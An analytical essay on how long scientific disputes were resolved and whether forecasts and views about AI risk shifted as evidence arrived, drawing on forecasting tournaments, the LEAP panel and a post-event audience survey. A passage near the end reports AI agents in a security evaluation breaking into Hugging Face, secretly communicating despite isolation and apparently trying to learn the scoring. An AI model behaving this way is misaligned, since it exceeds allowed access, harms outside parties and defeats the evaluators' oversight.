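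In 1964 John Bell proved that any hidden-variable theory without such instant effects must disagree with quantum mechanics about some experiments. A later version of his argument is short. Two particles fly apart to two detectors, each of which has two settings and always gives a result of +1 or −1. Suppose the particles already carry the answers for every setting, A and A′ on the left and B and B′ on the right, and that neither side's answers depend on the setting chosen on the other. Then consider

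S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

Because B and B′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. So S is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2.83 for certain pairs of particles. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but they can estimate the average of each product from many pairs.

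John Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first such experiment in 1972. The results agreed with quantum mechanics, though Clauser had hoped they would contradict it. Another team soon got the opposite result, but when Clauser repeated that team's experiment in 1976, his results again agreed with quantum mechanics.

Defenders of hidden variables could still blame the equipment. The detectors missed most of the particles, so the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. The settings also stayed fixed long enough for a signal to pass between the two sides. In 1982 Alain Aspect's team changed the settings while the particles were in flight, but its detectors still missed most of them. A team in Delft dealt with both problems in 2015, using detectors 1.3 kilometres apart. It measured S at 2.42 from 245 trials. Teams in Vienna and Colorado obtained statistically much stronger results that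 year. These results came 80 years after Einstein's paper and 51 years after Bell's.

Einstein and Bohr had both died before Bell published his proof. The experiments did not rule out Bohm's theory, because it includes instant effects. Physicists did not need the answer in order to act, and while they waited they used quantum mechanics to develop transistors and lasers. For the first 29 years, they lacked the theoretical argument needed to design a test. Some disputes that seem untestable today may likewise need someone to work out where the two sides' predictions differ before anyone builds new equipment.

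### How old the Earth is

Many early nineteenth-century geologists thought the Earth's age was practically unlimited. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, objected that the Earth is losing heat and must once have been molten. When a hot solid ball starts to cool, the temperature rises steeply with depth just below its surface. The rise becomes gentler as the cold outer layer thickens, so its steepness today gives the time since cooling began:

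age = (starting temperature)² / [π × diffusivity × (temperature rise per metre)²]

Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at about 100 million years from the diffusivity of rock (how quickly heat spreads through it), a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a temperature rise of about 36°C per kilometre of depth. The geophysicists England, Molnar and Richter (2007) report in *American Scientist* that he gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years to allow for uncertainty. He also calculated that the energy released when the Sun's material fell together could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The agreement between the two estimates probably made him more confident, and he later reduced his estimate of the Earth's age to about 20 million years.

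The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. England and colleagues find that Kelvin's method still gives between 24 million and 96 million years with modern figures, so better measurements would not have corrected his estimate. Adding heat from radioactivity to his calculation for the Earth hardly changes the answer either, though his error is usually blamed on not knowing about it. In 100 million years a solid Earth would lose heat only from its outer 100 kilometres or so, and little of the radioactive heat is produced there. His calculation for the Sun did need physics that was not yet known, because the Sun shines by nuclear fusion.

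Kelvin's mistake about the Earth was to assume that its interior is rigid. John Perry, an engineer and his former assistant, pointed this out in 1895. If hot rock deep down can flow, it keeps carrying heat towards the surface, so the steep rise in temperature with depth just below ground can last much longer. With a solid layer 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, Perry's model allows the Earth to be 2 or 3 billion years old.

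Kelvin knew from the tides that the Earth is as rigid as steel over short periods. Perry answered with one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets sink through apparently solid shoemaker's wax over a year. Kelvin missed the point and, in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), mainly rejected Perry's separate suggestion that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock.

Scientists began to date rocks by their radioactive decay in the years around Kelvin's death in 1907, and settled the Earth's age in the 1950s. No government had to act on the answer, but Kelvin's wrong answer affected other research. Charles Darwin, whose theory needed a lot of time, called Kelvin's views one of his "sorest troubles". England and colleagues think that geologists might have accepted the movement of continents decades earlier if they had heeded Perry's argument that the Earth's interior flows.

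### Comparing the evidence and the stakes

| Dispute | Wait for the test | Indirect evidence | Did anyone have to act? | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's motion | 295 years | Several different kinds, one misleading | No | Mostly later generations |
| Smoking | No trial ever | Several different kinds | Yes | Some doubters, but not Fisher |
| Engineered bacteria | About 8 years | Several different kinds | Yes | Many who had raised the alarm |
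| Hidden variables | 37 to 80 years | Little that could settle it | No | Some experimenters |
| Age of the Earth | About 90 years | Two calculations, wrong in the same direction | No | Mostly newcomers |

As with proxies, indirect evidence was most reliable when its parts could fail independently. Comparisons of smokers with non-smokers all shared the weakness that Fisher identified, but the historical trend had different weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to improvements in diagnosis.

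Kelvin's case is more worrying because his calculations for the Earth and the Sun failed for different reasons and still agreed. Both assumed that known physics was complete, and anything he had left out, such as a new source of energy or a faster way of moving heat, was likely to make his estimates too low. His ranges were also so wide that their agreement was not very surprising. The geologists had cruder evidence for a longer history, and Kelvin should have treated it as a sign that an assumption was wrong. But their estimates were often at least as far off as his.

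When nobody had to act, scientists could leave a question open for decades with little harm. Smoking and engineered bacteria did require decisions, which came at very different speeds. Biologists restricted their own work within four years of Pollack's phone call, before anyone had seen harm, while the US government took until 1966 to require a warning on cigarettes, which were already killing people. The biologists had few outside opponents with money at stake, and their rules were easy to loosen, whereas a powerful industry fought the cigarette warnings. The evidence against cigarettes was much stronger, so the strength of the evidence explains very little of the difference.

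Under the threshold rule, both decisions were reasonable when governments and scientists finally made them. A warning label is a small burden, and so is a temporary restriction on a few experiments compared with an epidemic. The biologists' caution was reasonable even though the danger turned out to be small. They could not have known that in 1975, and their rules gave them time to find out.

### Whether science advances by funerals

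The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, but this was not true of everyone in these five disputes. Graham, Watson and Clauser accepted a conclusion they had at first doubted or hoped was false. Fisher, Kelvin and Einstein do seem to fit Planck's description.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the idea on a large scale. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow research areas with about 31,000 similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. The timing of a death does not depend on how a field is progressing, so a difference that appears only afterwards is probably an effect of the death.

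| After the star's death | Change in papers published |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | about +38% |

Most of the extra papers came from people who had worked in other areas. They worked on the field's main questions, but used newer ideas and relied less on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept these people out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, and they stayed away longer when the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled much of the funding.

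This supports part of Planck's saying, since a leader's death does let in new people and ideas. The study counted papers and grants, not beliefs, so it does not show that the leaders were wrong or that their followers refused to change their minds. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their work in the new area partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields that depend on expensive shared equipment.

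They also studied the ordinary progress of a field, not great disputes like the one over the Earth's motion. They note that earlier studies of such disputes gave little support to the idea that older scientists accept new theories more slowly. David Hull and colleagues found in 1978 that age had almost no relation to how quickly British scientists accepted evolution, although the few who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older on average. So people waiting for a dispute to end have some reason to expect persuasion to work on most scientists, but less to expect it to work on the most committed.

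### Why remembered disputes mislead

These five disputes are a biased sample. People remember them because they involved famous scientists, lasted a long time and ended clearly. Quickly settled disputes make dull stories, and unsettled ones have no ending to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that indirect evidence points the right way in 60 of 100 disputes, and that historians write about half of those 60 but only an eighth of the other 40. Readers will hear of 30 successes and 5 failures, and conclude that indirect evidence is right 86% of the time.

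Early evidence has also misled people in less famous cases. Zhang and Small describe how the chemist Linus Pauling and a colleague compared 100 dying cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin C patients lived about 210 days on average, and the others about 50. The difference looked as impressive as the figures on smoking, and Pauling began taking large doses himself. But doctors seem to have judged the vitamin C patients to be beyond treatment at an earlier stage of their illness, so they had longer to live from the start. Several randomised trials later found no benefit. Trials of surrogate endpoints have produced similar disappointments.

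Retelling also changes the cases that people do remember. Perry published the correction to Kelvin in *Nature* in 1895, using physics that Kelvin already knew. Yet the story that radioactivity refuted Kelvin survives, partly because the physicist Ernest Rutherford liked to tell it, including how he flattered the old man in the audience at a lecture in 1904. In that version, nobody could have corrected Kelvin until physicists discovered radioactivity.

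People arguing about AI can easily choose the historical case that suits them. Ana could cite tobacco to show that waiting for proof leads to deaths, and Ben could cite recombinant DNA to show that frightening technologies often turn out to be safe. Neither example is much evidence of how often such fears come true. A fairer method would be to take every warning about a new technology published in a few leading journals in, say, 1970, including the warnings now forgotten, and record how each one turned out.

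Even a fair sample of past disputes would differ from Ana and Ben's in an important way, because nobody has yet built the systems they are arguing about. The stars, smokers, bacteria, particles and rocks in the earlier disputes all existed while people argued about them, so researchers could keep collecting evidence until the answer became clear.

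## Whether views on AI have moved as evidence arrived

AI progress since 2022 has settled many questions about what was then the near future. Researchers had collected forecasts on some of these questions, and their records show who was right and, in a few cases, whether people later changed their minds about the more distant future.

### Four months of persuasion

A group of 169 specialists and superforecasters joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer of 2022. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially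 change either group's views.

Under Bayes' rule, each side should have changed its view at least a little, because the considered opinion of a capable opponent is some evidence. Karger and colleagues find the failure to do so less puzzling if people mostly look for support for what they already think, especially when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk.

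Making extreme forecasts only about the distant future is equally consistent with honest reasoning. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts about 2025 and alarming ones about 2100. The explanation that forecasters are avoiding embarrassment also applies to both sides, since a superforecaster who dismisses extinction by 2100 is equally safe from it. A specialist also gains little new evidence from an argument they have heard many times, however long the discussion lasts.

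### The first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
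| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected the olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts' forecasts of AI progress more. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7 (8.6% over 2.3%). Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent. They all partly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly, so the combined evidence is much weaker than a ratio of 65.

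Experts did worse on green technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

### What the missing correlation shows

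The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants with the best short-range forecasting records were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between accuracy and various risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

This does not mean that skill at short-range forecasting has no bearing on long-range judgement. With only 38 questions, a participant's score depends a lot on luck, and luck hides a correlation that really exists:

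observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, and skill accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores. The observed correlation would then be about 0.13, and a study of 169 people would miss it more often than not.

The scores also combine very different subjects. Someone who expected rapid progress in every technology would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a more relevant proxy for judgement about AI, but there were even fewer of those questions.

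The correlation also compares different people, not the same people before and after the results. The risk estimates date from 2022, so they cannot show whether superforecasters became more worried when AI won the gold medal. It is not obvious that the medal should have worried them more. If someone thinks extinction is unlikely because people are hard to kill, an AI's success in a mathematics contest is almost no evidence either way.

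### Asking the same people again

The repeated LEAP survey is better suited to measuring change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 the participants forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered the same question again in April and May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

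| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If people had just answered inconsistently, about as many would have raised their forecasts as lowered them. Many of the large changes may therefore be noise, with a modest upward shift overall.

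The shift halved the gap between the two groups' averages, from 0.36 to 0.17, without anyone organising a debate. In 2025, superforecasters most often considered level 7, a "technology of the decade", the likeliest. By 2026 they most often chose level 8, a "technology of the century", which was also the experts' most common choice.

People should update only on what surprises them, so whether a small change was reasonable depends on how much of the year's progress the panel had already expected. Some of that progress was clearly faster than the panel expected. In the spring survey, participants forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. METR measured a new model at 3.1 hours before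 the survey closed.

Mathematics is another example. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved only one. By the end of November 2026, AI had produced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. If the 60% were spread evenly over the period, it would have implied only about a 5% chance of such a result on any of the problems by then.

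Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other tests, though it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. These forecasters had seen much more recent evidence than the tournament's participants, so the comparison does not show that people have become better at predicting several years ahead.

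Some people have changed their minds a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how AI's progress on large software projects led one researcher to raise their probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concluded that they were close.

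De Neufville's reasons include AI's success on open mathematical problems and its results in forecasting contests. Both of these people changed their views about what AI can do, which the evidence showed fairly directly, and they could do so without changing their opinions about extinction.

### Risk if progress is slow or rapid

In May and June 2026, LEAP's participants gave forecasts of catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They considered one future in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

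| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of progress therefore looks like a good crux. Suppose an expert with these views gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, ignoring anything in between. The expert's overall risk estimate for 2100 would be 4%, and learning which future had arrived would provide about 8% of the maximum informativeness. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, no question with a 2030 deadline reached more than 2.4% for the median member of either group. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and definitions. "Rapid progress" also combines many separate developments, so it should be more informative than any one of them.

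Superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than experts on every question about harm. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

These forecasts show how worried people were in mid-2026, but not whether they had become more worried. The next survey, in June and July, was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The experts associated rapid progress with greater benefits as well as greater risks, so the panel's higher forecasts of AI's impact are not necessarily a sign of greater worry. The panel is due to run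 for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, so there is time to repeat the questions about risk.

### What became of the 2023 cruxes

Participants in the 2023 study said what they would believe if certain things happened by 2030. Events in 2026 bear on several of the study's questions, most clearly in mathematics. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. AI would count as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that prompts to it had identified the key pieces of the solution.

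In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, so the proof fits the wording, though the panel makes the formal decision.

The table gives each group's median risk of existential catastrophe after a yes and after a no, for this question and three others.

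| By 2030 | Concerned: yes | Concerned: no | Sceptics: yes | Sceptics: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 18% | 21.3% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI that seeks power | 30% | 17.8% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 26% | 21% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

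These answers imply that the Riemann proof should hardly change anyone's view of the risk. The concerned group's median had already fallen to 20% by the end of the study. But participants had spent only about ten minutes on the question, which would also have counted a proof by a specialised program in 2029. The actual proof came about three years before the deadline, from a model in a family that also does many other kinds of work. Those details could justify a larger update than participants had predicted, as the type of system did for Christiano's olympiad rule.

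Questions about dangerous behaviour are harder to settle. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that many had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

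A break-in does not by itself answer the study's best shared crux, which one version labelled "evidence of misalignment". Answering it requires showing that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and a break-in may show only skill at hacking.

The "power-seeking" question was about a "significant concrete example" of such behaviour, but it defined this as a demonstrated ability to deceive human experts for a sustained period. Agents that communicate secretly might or might not meet that definition, and the question does not specify who decides.

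The question about disabling an AI is closer to being answered yes, because its list of power-seeking behaviours includes autonomous hacking. A yes also requires that the developer try to disable or destroy the system, and that the system cost at least $10 million to develop. Stopping a group of agents might count as disabling the system, or it might only end one use of a model that remains available. A sceptic could also object that agents in a security evaluation were instructed to hack something, so their behaviour was not fully autonomous.

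AI forecasting is close to the threshold in the last row. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions, though its ability to make conditional forecasts still needs testing. The 2023 question cannot resolve yet because it specifies a contest in 2030.

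The questions that have resolved so far are a biased test of the two groups. A question can resolve yes before its deadline, but it can't resolve no until the deadline passes. Early results will therefore mostly be yeses, which favour whichever group gave higher probabilities. The concerned group did so on most of the questions, though on mathematics it gave 10% and the sceptics gave 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues expect to compare the groups' accuracy in 2030. One of their cruxes also depends on a new survey of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters that year, to see whether their median risk estimate has reached 5%. Asking the original 22 participants about the risk now would be more useful than waiting, because it would show whether the Riemann proof affected them as little as they had predicted. LEAP's forecasts cannot show this, since they come from different people and concern a different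 kind of catastrophe.

### An audience with less to unlearn

People who are newer to the subject may change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. His co-author, Greg Kestin, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

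Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI would be to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Rose | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
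| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern is what we would expect from Bayes' rule if the arguments were new evidence to some people and already familiar to others. That familiarity would also help explain why four months of discussion barely moved the specialists in the 2022 tournament.

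But social pressure could also explain the result. People had just listened to an author argue that AI could kill everyone, and some may have given the answer that seemed expected, even anonymously. They also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand. No comparison group heard a sceptic instead.

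Nine people in the least familiar group changed their answers, and all nine moved upward. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. Kestin and Soares compare this with a hypothesis, chosen after seeing the data, under which every change was certain to be upward, and so report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1. If they had instead treated every possible chance of an upward move as equally likely beforehand, the ratio would be about 51 to 1. Either ratio is strong evidence that the changes were not random, but neither helps determine whether good arguments or social pressure caused them.

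Before the event, people who already knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than people who knew little about them. This also raises doubt about whether hearing the case for concern has a large and lasting effect. If it did, the familiar group should have been more worried, unless they had also heard good replies or the event had attracted unusually worried newcomers. Surveying the same audience again several months later would show whether the newcomers' higher estimates lasted.
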